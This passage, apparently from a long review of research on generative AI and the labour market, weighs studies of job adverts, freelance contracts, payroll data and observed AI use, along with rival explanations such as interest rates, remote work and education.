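As predicted, the number of job adverts fell by 13% in occupations prone to automation and rose by 20% in those prone to augmentation. The skills employers asked for also changed as predicted, with 7% fewer listed in the first group and more AI-related skills, such as writing prompts, in the second.

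The augmentation score needs care, because it involves no observation of people working with AI. Like the ILO's index, it treats a mix of exposed and unexposed tasks as a sign that a person will stay in the job. As an illustration, let s be the share of exposed tasks, and multiply it by the unexposed share. A factor of 4 makes the result run from 0 to 1:

Augmentation = 4 × s × (1 − s)

| Exposed tasks out of ten | Automation score | Augmentation score |
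|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

The occupation in the middle row gets the top score for augmentation even if AI does all five exposed tasks alone. So the 20% rise is evidence that employers want people for jobs with both exposed and unexposed tasks, but those people might not share any single task with AI.

Demand for mixed jobs may hold up. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, find that a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises. The fall is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can put their effort into the others. This resembles the focus mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb describe.

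But the occupations also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The examples of augmentation-prone jobs include microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists, and hospitals and laboratories might have wanted more of them after 2022 even without AI.

### Whether the fall began with ChatGPT

The main evidence against blaming AI for the missing adverts comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares adverts for occupations more and less exposed to AI in each quarter from 2018 to 2025. Its exposure measure gives more weight to tasks that people mostly automate with Claude, so it should pick out the jobs most at risk.

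Adverts for the exposed group began falling behind before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. There was no clear extra drop afterwards, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI had caused the decline, the two groups should have moved together until ChatGPT's release and then diverged. Within the same exposed occupations, adverts for junior positions fell no further than adverts for senior ones.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) describes one explanation, from Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet. Occupations exposed to AI are concentrated in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates, and US rates rose sharply in 2022. The Harvard study found its largest reductions in finance and technology, so part of its 13% may be due to interest rates. Simply comparing the years before and after ChatGPT would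 count a decline that began in early 2022 as an effect of AI.

One partial remedy is to compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily it could replace the worker. A shock that hits all exposed occupations alike then largely cancels out. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025) makes this comparison with 285 million adverts and still finds a decline for the more replaceable roles. This is better evidence of substitution, but employers may also cut their most replaceable roles first in an ordinary downturn.

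The New York Fed's data also end before AI agents were in wide use. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) study 1,784 listed companies. They measure each company's exposure to AI agents by how much its share price moves in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. They then follow the companies' job adverts after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code.

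The number of adverts grew 4.7% less over the next six months for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Before the release, more and less exposed companies had shown no clear difference, the pattern the New York Fed looked for and didn't find. Adverts for non-senior jobs grew 4.5% less, with no clear change for senior ones. The number of adverts in which employers expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, while the rest grew 5.2% less.

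That looks like substitution for junior staff who don't work with AI. However, share prices reflect what investors believe, and a company can be exposed because AI agents threaten its products. A software firm whose customers start building their own tools may stop hiring even though it hasn't handed any of its work to AI. Borri and colleagues found that exposed firms later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings, but the difference was only 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation.

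### Both effects in one job

All these studies sort whole occupations or firms. In *Beyond the Binary*, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, sorted individual skills instead (Sigelman, Francis and colleagues, 2026). It used millions of job adverts to compare demand for skills exposed to automation, skills exposed to augmentation, and other skills as a baseline. Compared with the baseline, demand was 16% more likely to fall for automation-exposed skills and 7% more likely to rise for augmentation-exposed skills.

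These are relative differences. If an ordinary skill had a 50% chance of losing demand, a skill exposed to automation would have a 58% chance. If an ordinary skill had a 50% chance of gaining demand, a skill exposed to augmentation would have a 53.5% chance. The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they are too small to predict what will happen to any particular skill.

Sigelman and colleagues also found that the jobs with the most automation had the most augmentation. The CHRO Association's *New data finds AI is reshaping jobs, not replacing them* quotes their example of a project manager, who loses scheduling to AI but keeps the strategic responsibilities. A method that classifies each occupation as either automated or augmented can't easily capture this overlap. In the illustration above, a job with nine exposed tasks out of ten can't score highly on augmentation,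 but the Burning Glass result suggests such jobs may be changing in both ways.

A skill can also disappear from adverts because employers take it for granted. Few law firms ask for word-processing skills, although lawyers routinely use word processors. An occupation whose adverts list many skills also has more chances to show both rises and falls, which could explain some of the overlap.

### Which jobs, and what is in them

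Employers can respond to AI by advertising different jobs or by changing the tasks in the same jobs. Wang and colleagues separate the two. They sampled 9.4 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each. They used a second model to label the tasks with Eloundou and colleagues' categories, then calculated an exposure score, β, for each advert. The labelling standard was the same for old and new adverts, so average exposure could change only if the adverts changed.

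Suppose a law firm advertises for two kinds of lawyer. The figures are invented.

| | Share of adverts, before and after | Exposure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 50%, then 40% | 0.6, then 0.5 |
| Trial lawyers | 50%, then 60% | 0.3, then 0.3 |

Average exposure falls from 0.45 to 0.38. The drop of 0.07 has three parts:

- **Reallocation** (new shares, old exposure): −0.10 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.3 = −0.03
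- **Redesign** (old shares, new exposure): 0.50 × −0.1 = −0.05
- **Interaction** (both changes at once): −0.10 × −0.1 = +0.01

Wang and colleagues did this for about 25,000 combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, using 2021 as the starting point. From the third quarter of 2023, the parts were as follows:

| Adverts | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
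| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

The percentages use absolute values, so a part that raises exposure still adds to the total. In the law firm, the three parts would be 33%, 56% and 11%.

These percentages are also shares of a small change. Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, a drop of about a twentieth of the standard deviation between adverts. Employers advertised different jobs and also rewrote the ones they kept advertising, and a fixed score for each occupation would miss the rewriting. The same pattern appeared within industries, so a shift of hiring away from finance, for example, can't explain all of it.

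Evidence that a job has been redesigned doesn't show who now does the dropped task. If an advert for a contract lawyer no longer mentions drafting, AI may draft alone, or lawyers may draft with AI so quickly that the task is no longer worth listing. The wording may also have changed because employers used AI to write the advert. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) reports a growing share of AI-modified text in small companies' adverts on LinkedIn. If an advert describes the same work in different words, measured exposure to AI can change even though the job hasn't.

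### Contracts for single tasks

On a freelance platform, a client can buy one translation or logo without hiring anybody permanently. A contract is therefore often close to a single task, which makes it easier to see what AI might be replacing. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) points out that the work is mostly short-term and on demand, so it also responds quickly to a change in what clients want.

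In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared job posts for writing and coding, which they considered prone to automation, with posts for work that depends on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual work. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and writing posts fell the most.

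The 21% is a relative figure, so it partly depends on the comparison group. It would have been the same if writing and coding had stayed at 100 posts while manual work grew from 100 to 127.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted posts more finely, into 116 groups of skills, and had a language model label each group as replaceable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% compared with the earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Total demand on the platform still rose. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, and requests for AI chatbots nearly tripled.

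The growth in chatbot work doesn't mean that AI made existing freelancers more valuable. A translator can't easily become a chatbot developer, and demand for beginners fell even in the complementary groups.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found much smaller losses on Upwork, a large freelance platform. Freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. One likely reason is that this study followed freelancers, while the other two counted job posts. A writer who loses blog work can bid for editing work, so a large fall in one kind of request may have a smaller effect on each freelancer.

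Experienced freelancers lost the most in that study. This fits the idea that AI levels expertise, because a client who can get decent text from AI has less reason to pay extra for a freelancer with a strong record. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for beginners fell, but in a different part of the market, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

#### What people do in ChatGPT and what they still buy

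In a newer study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared freelance work directly with AI use. They sorted ChatGPT conversations and Upwork posts into the same 63 categories, then checked whether the categories that were relatively common in ChatGPT made up a smaller share of Upwork posts in late 2025 than in early 2023. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the answer.

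In 43 of the 63 categories, market share changed as substitution would predict, falling for work that was common in ChatGPT use and rising for work that was less common there. Content writing showed the clearest loss, while video and animation gained about a third relative to the whole marketplace. Of the other 20 categories, six were common in ChatGPT use but gained share, and 14 were less common but lost share.

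A category can gain share without gaining work. Posts on Upwork fell overall during this period, and if they had fallen by a quarter, a category whose share grew by a third would have had the same number of posts as before. The ChatGPT sample also covers only consumer accounts, so it would miss a company that uses a coding agent for its website. Web development was rare in the sample but lost more share than any other category between early 2025 and early 2026. Corporate and contract law gained half a percentage point over the same period, although people can easily ask ChatGPT about contracts.

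The content of the posts changed too. Chin and colleagues class a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills or tools, or for somebody to improve AI's output. They compared these with other posts in the same category and month:

| AI-related posts compared with others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
| Hourly rate offered | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | 41% more |

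If clients paid the rates they offered, an hourly contract would be worth about 43% more (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43), with 41% more hours at a rate only 1.5% higher. Clients also combined tasks in less familiar ways, such as AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in AI-related posts had been rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts.

This supports the idea that AI changes which tasks people bundle together. It doesn't show that using AI makes a given project larger, because a client who mentions AI may have planned a more ambitious project from the start.

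Employees would probably be affected less in the short run than freelancers on platforms. A client can stop ordering blog posts without dismissing anyone or giving notice. A law firm that wants less drafting still employs the lawyer, who also knows the clients and can spend the time on something else. The tasks in freelance jobs are easy to separate, so the 20–50% fall for writing and translation is a poor forecast for staff whose jobs include many other tasks.

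### Adverts without hires, and staff without adverts

AI also makes job adverts quicker to write. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) offered AI-written first drafts to randomly chosen employers on an online labour market. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job than employers without the offer, but they made no more matches with workers. If 19% more adverts lead to the same number of matches, each advert is about 16% less likely to lead to one.

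The additional adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. A researcher who only counted adverts would have recorded a 19% rise in demand that didn't exist, almost as large as the 20% rise in the Harvard study. The experiment covers only one platform, so it can't show how much of the Harvard figure comes from adverts being easier to write. The effect could be stronger in occupations where managers already use AI every day, and it would also hide part of any fall in demand elsewhere.

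Researchers who use adverts generally know that the number of adverts may not match actual hiring. Gregor Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders*, for example, treats it as a stand-in for hiring demand. Counting filled jobs is a better check. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, did this on a freelance platform and found that filled jobs fell in markets where AI mostly displaced freelancers and rose where it mostly made them more productive. So the losses and gains on freelance platforms don't just reflect changes in how many jobs clients post. But the platform limited how much data they could retrieve, so this check left out translation and web development, two of its most popular fields.

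Job adverts and freelance contracts leave out people who are already employed. A firm can change the work of its entire staff without posting an advert, and hiring can fall a long way before the size of the staff changes noticeably. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that firms hired 29% fewer technical staff per quarter a year after adopting an AI coding assistant, with no effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. If a law firm with 200 lawyers normally hires ten each quarter, a 29% cut means about three fewer hires a quarter, or 1.5% of its lawyers. Its adverts would suggest a sharp fall in demand, but they wouldn't show whether the 200 lawyers already there had gained better work or now spent their days checking drafts.

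## Comparing employment across occupations

Payroll records cover a firm's existing employees as well as its new hires. With enough of these records, researchers can rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare how employment has changed at each level. Employment in the more exposed occupations should fall behind employment elsewhere if AI substitutes for those workers, and grow faster if it complements them. Payroll records don't show how people do their tasks, so researchers have to get that information from usage records.

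### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with over 26 million workers. The August 2026 revision follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms with records for every month, so the totals don't change when firms join or leave ADP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main charts monthly on its website, using a nearly identical sample of 25,000 firms.

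Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by β, the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, and split them into fifths. Paralegals are in the most exposed fifth, lawyers in the next and plumbers in the least exposed. Employment then changed as follows between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026:

| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
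| Most exposed fifth, all ages | +4% |
| Two most exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | −11% |
| Other three fifths, ages 22–25 | +10% |
| Two most exposed fifths, ages 35–49 | about +10% |

The headline figure comes from the two rows for young workers:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. This is compatible with the gap because workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

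The 19% gap could overstate job losses, because workers who move from exposed occupations to less exposed ones widen it without losing work. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the exposed occupations and 43 in the others. If 6 of the 57 had moved to the other occupations, exposed employment would have fallen by 11% and other employment would have risen by 14%, a gap of 21%, although all 100 still had work. Such moves may explain part of the 19% gap, since total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 2%. But employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5–16% at every age, so the 10% growth for young workers isn't unusually high.

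These comparisons also need care because ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in missing occupations from a worker's earlier or later records where they can. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with this step and by 8% without it. The pattern is the same in both versions, but a third of the decline in that group depends on how they treat the missing titles.

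#### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young people were hired into highly exposed jobs diverged from the rate for jobs with little exposure. Fewer workers have been leaving their jobs at all levels of exposure since 2022, and young people's departures from highly exposed jobs fell at least as much as their departures from jobs with little exposure.

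Changes in hiring quickly affect how many people aged 22–25 are employed in an occupation, because workers leave that age group within four years. Suppose some law firms hire 25 people a year at age 22, and all of them stay. The firms then have 100 lawyers aged 22–25. If they cut hiring to 22 a year, they will have 88 lawyers in that age group after four years, 12% fewer, without dismissing anyone.

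Firms could also be hiring less for reasons unrelated to AI. Jobs more exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people start them later, and a general hiring slowdown would reduce employment among 22–25-year-olds more in those jobs than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in occupations with few graduates and among workers aged 18–21.

Base pay has changed much less than employment. Firms are often slow to cut pay, so starting salaries may not fall even if firms want fewer junior workers. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many of the most exposed jobs.

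### Automation and complementary use in one equation

To test whether the way people use AI matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give each occupation three scores from Anthropic's records of Claude use: how much of the use is automation, how much is complementary, and how much use there is in total. They fit one equation for each age group:

Change in employment = a + b₁ × automation + b₂ × complementary use + b₃ × total use

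All three scores are in standard deviations. They go into the same equation because they are correlated, so comparing occupations on automation alone could pick up the effect of heavy use in general. The coefficient b₁ compares occupations that differ by one standard deviation in automation but have the same total use and complementary use.

| Age | Automation | Complementary use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
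| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% | −2.9% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% | −1.7% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% | −2.3% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% | −2.0% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |

Among the youngest workers, employment is about 10% lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. This gap shrinks steadily with age and is statistically significant only for the two youngest groups. Complementary use has no clear association with employment among young workers. The 95% confidence interval, about −2.5% to +5.7%, rules out a loss as large as the one for automation but not a small loss. Among workers aged 41–49, more complementary use is associated with 2.4% higher employment, a small but statistically significant difference.

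The table uses data on Claude from March 2025. With three later releases combined, the results are −8.4% for automation among the youngest and the same +2.4% for complementary use at ages 41–49, so the main results don't depend on one batch of conversations.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the division of work between people and AI is related to demand for workers. It fits the idea that AI can substitute for junior workers and complement experienced staff in the same occupation. The strength of the evidence depends largely on the usage scores.

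#### What the scores can support

Occupations that rank low for complementary use are mostly ones where people hardly use Claude. In the two lowest fifths, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33–0.47% in the other three. In a sample of a million conversations, 0.01% is 100. Many conversations in the lowest groups also fit neither category. These groups include welders, warehouse labourers and production supervisors, so comparing occupations with low and high complementary use partly means comparing manual work with office work.

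The equation deals with some of this by including total use, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar charts when they leave out occupations with little use. But the coefficient for complementary use doesn't show what would happen if people switched to it from automation, which would be most useful to know. In an occupation with recorded use, the shares for automation, complementary use and neither add up to 100%, so if automation's share stays constant, a larger share for complementary use must mean a smaller share of conversations that fit neither category.

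The occupations with high complementary use are also a mixed group. In the March 2025 data, they include registered nurses and maintenance workers. Hospitals have many reasons to hire experienced nurses that are unrelated to Claude, and such hiring could account for a difference of 2.4%.

Each occupation also has a single automation score for all ages. An accountant aged 23 and one aged 55 get the same score, although the younger one may use Claude mostly to learn and the older one mostly to delegate. The equation can therefore show that employment changed differently by age, but not that AI took over young people's tasks in particular.

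The drop in junior hiring could also have led to automation. Claude's usage data start in 2025, after the gap had opened. If a firm stopped hiring juniors in 2023 to save money, its senior staff may have begun giving the leftover work to AI. The data would show the same link between automation and fewer young workers, but cost-cutting would have caused both. Automation might still explain why the firm never resumed hiring juniors.

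### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. To test rival explanations, they compare young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths before and after adjusting for other features of the occupations. These figures are for firms with records since 2018:

| Adjusted for | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
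|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

#### Trends that began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, M. R. Frank and co-authors used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations, such as computing, normally claim much less often than those in unexposed ones, such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, claims in the exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

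Benefit claims aren't a good test of the Stanford result, however, because they come from people who have lost a job, while the Stanford gap comes from people firms didn't hire. Frank and co-authors acknowledge that many new graduates can't claim at all.

In their second and more relevant test, they followed the first jobs of more than 10 million graduates on LinkedIn. They found that even before ChatGPT was released, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. Those graduates were also getting a smaller share of the best-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

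Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends began early, but they think the end of a temporary pandemic boom explains the first part of the decline. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations, compared with their less exposed peers, rose by 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by about November 2022. If the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

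This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that AI caused those 17 points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in a February 2026 analysis, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls. The lab adds that earlier declines probably had other causes. If so, AI would account for at most part of the 19%.

The lack of a sudden break in November 2022 isn't strong evidence against an effect from AI. Frank and co-authors point out that models improved gradually and that ChatGPT's launch mainly changed public awareness. A law firm, for example, had little reason to cancel its graduate hiring as soon as ChatGPT launched. If AI's effects grew as the technology improved, they would be more likely to slowly widen employment gaps between occupations than to cause a sudden drop, but several other changes could produce the same pattern.

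#### Interest rates

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, and Frank and co-authors found that the position of exposed occupations closely followed the central bank's rate. The period after ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on benefit claims, but it had no clear additional effect once they controlled for the rate. However, rates rose steeply only once in this period, so almost anything else that changed in 2022 and 2023 would also follow them fairly closely.

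In the Stanford data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the results very little. This test is limited because the sensitivity measure is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology and finance in 2022. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the employment gap kept growing after rates fell.

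In *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, Tucker (2026) estimated that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, but found no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring where AI exposure was highest.

#### Remote work

Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, since both mostly involve a computer. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have therefore confused the effects of remote work and AI. They use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In their estimates, a two-standard-deviation rise in either AI exposure or remote work, taken separately, predicts a fall of about five percentage points by 2025 in the junior share of new hires. When both are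 in the same equation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A plausible reason is that juniors need training, and experienced staff find it harder to train people they rarely meet. The University of Warwick's summary of the research, *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, suggests that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring.

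Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the same equation to their payroll data and got the opposite result. The figures are changes in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025, in percentage points per standard deviation:

| | Taken separately | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job adverts, and define junior workers by role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define them by age. A 24-year-old team leader is therefore junior by age but not by role, while a 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job is junior by role but not by age.

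AI exposure and suitability for remote work overlap so much that the result depends on the occupations where they differ. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but can't do their jobs from home. Lawyers mostly can, but they are less exposed than workers in other jobs that suit remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in more exposed jobs fell behind even among occupations that can't be done remotely, and remote work doesn't explain that well. But two large studies used the same equation and got opposite answers, so the question is still open.

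The two causes may also have worked together. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a Forked Lightning blog post on the dispute, argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines could read. A law firm that started sending its juniors written instructions for each task in 2020 would have found it easier to send those instructions to an AI system in 2024.

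#### Education

Adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation halves the estimate, from −17.9 to −9.1 points. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts the estimate from −19.3 to −5.9, which is no longer statistically significant.

Whether to adjust for the share of graduates depends on why young graduates are struggling. If the cause is something other than AI, such as disrupted studies in the pandemic, the lower, adjusted figure is better. If AI is most capable of what people learn from books and lectures, the share of graduates partly measures what AI can do, and adjusting for it removes some of AI's own effect. Researchers can't tell from the data which is right, because exposure and education overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates.

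Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the idea that AI replaces "codified" knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and complements "tacit" knowledge, which comes from practice. They used a language model to score over 7,500 job titles on both. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the difference is not significant after adjusting for the share of graduates. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, with or without the adjustment. The claim about young workers, which matters most here, is therefore less certain than the claim about experienced workers.

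Among occupations with few graduates, the least exposed to AI grew and the most exposed shrank, which suggests that AI played a role. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. Most professions are in this second group, so the 19% figure may not apply to young workers in fields such as law or accounting.

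The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't the main cause. This is a reasonable argument about the whole youth labour market, but it can't rule out an effect in particular occupations, some of which employ few graduates.

The equation that separates automation from complementary use does not adjust for education, remote work or interest rates. Adding these adjustments might also shrink its 9.8% figure for automation, and researchers with access to the data could check this fairly easily.

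#### Weaker results in national surveys

Large firms and occupations exposed to AI are overrepresented among ADP's clients compared with the whole economy. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed after January 2021. If a young programmer joins a start-up founded after that date instead of a bank in the sample, the data show less hiring at the bank but not the job at the start-up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey that was available up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The difference varies a lot by sector:

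| Sector | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |

The two sources give very similar estimates for the sector that employs most lawyers, accountants and programmers, although the survey's interval there is wide, from −35 to −7. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government. Part of that difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024. Counting respondents without weights gives an overall gap of −4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

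Tucker's administrative data point in the same direction as the payroll data. In *You're (not) Hired*, early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries and states, mainly because firms hired fewer people. These records cover far more employers than ADP's sample, but they list industries instead of occupations, so a drop in hiring at law firms could include receptionists as well as lawyers.

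Another check compares occupations within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm can't affect the result. With loose requirements for including firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed. With the stricter requirements of the 2025 version, the estimated decline has shrunk from about 12% to 5% and is no longer statistically significant, largely because the team changed how it matches and fills in job titles. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say this raises "legitimate questions" about the role of AI and about how far the pattern applies outside their sample.

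### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of unemployment and hiring that uses a measure called observed exposure, which combines β with records of actual use. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for a language model and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

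Suppose two of the junior lawyer's tasks count: the search, which took 6 of the 40 hours and which AI now does alone, and the drafting, which took 12 hours and which the lawyer shares with AI. The score is then:

Observed exposure = (1 × 6 + 0.5 × 12) / 40 = 0.30

If lawyers began handing over whole drafts, the score would rise to 0.45, while β would stay the same. This makes observed exposure better suited to tracking automation as it spreads. But giving augmentation half weight means assuming that it threatens a job half as much as automation does. Using the Stanford equation, researchers found no clear employment loss from complementary use, so a weight of zero might be more accurate. Because the score combines both kinds of use, it also can't show whether their effects on employment differ.

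Actual use fell well short of what seemed possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work was feasible for a language model by the 2023 ratings, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%. 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had a score of zero. The data on Claude stop in late 2025, so coverage has probably risen since.

Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no measured exposure. Unemployment trends in the two groups have been similar since ChatGPT came out. The survey can detect a difference of about one percentage point, so smaller effects could go unnoticed, but a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6% would have been visible.

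Hiring of young workers into the most exposed occupations appears to have slowed. Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22–25 start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release is 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such fall. TechInformed, a trade news site, notes that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results on 8 March because the labels for the two groups were swapped, so readers of an early copy could draw the opposite conclusion.

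Unemployment among exposed workers can hold steady while hiring falls. The survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so it doesn't count a law graduate who has never had a job as an unemployed legal worker. Other people who aren't hired may stay in a job they meant to leave, take work in a different field or go back to university, and they wouldn't add to unemployment among exposed workers either.

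The 14% is also roughly in line with the payroll data. In the law firm example, a 12% cut in hiring eventually reduced the number of young lawyers by 12%, so a 14% cut would reduce it by 14%. Both studies find a modest fall in hiring that is limited to young people and easy to miss in the national totals. Both also have the weakness that they rely on the 2023 exposure ratings and compare office jobs with mostly manual ones.

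Neither study has data on which employers use AI. ADP removes firms' identities before sharing its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. States with heavy use may also have more technology firms and more remote work, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the other explanations. Frank and co-authors conclude that settling the question will require records linking workers to firms known to have adopted AI.

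## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

A lawyer whose firm uses AI every day has the same exposure score as a lawyer whose firm has never bought a licence. Researchers who compare occupations therefore have to assume that AI reached the jobs it could affect. If they know which firms have adopted AI, they can instead check whether employment changed at those firms but not at similar firms in the same industry that haven't adopted it. This comparison largely removes the effect of anything that hits both groups, such as a bad year for all law firms.

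The method requires an early record of which firms use AI, linked to records of their employees. Few countries have both, but Denmark does, and two careful studies there reached different conclusions.

### Danish firms that started in 2023

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a September working paper from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, proceed in four steps:

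1. They find adopters in the official survey of firms' use of technology. A firm qualifies if it first reported using AI in 2023. The EU's statistics office dropped the AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so researchers can tell new users from old ones.
2. They link each firm to a register of every wage payment in Denmark, month by month.
3. They use each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate the path it was on, and extend that path forward.
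4. They measure how far each firm has departed from its own path, and compare adopters with firms in the same detailed industry that report no AI use.

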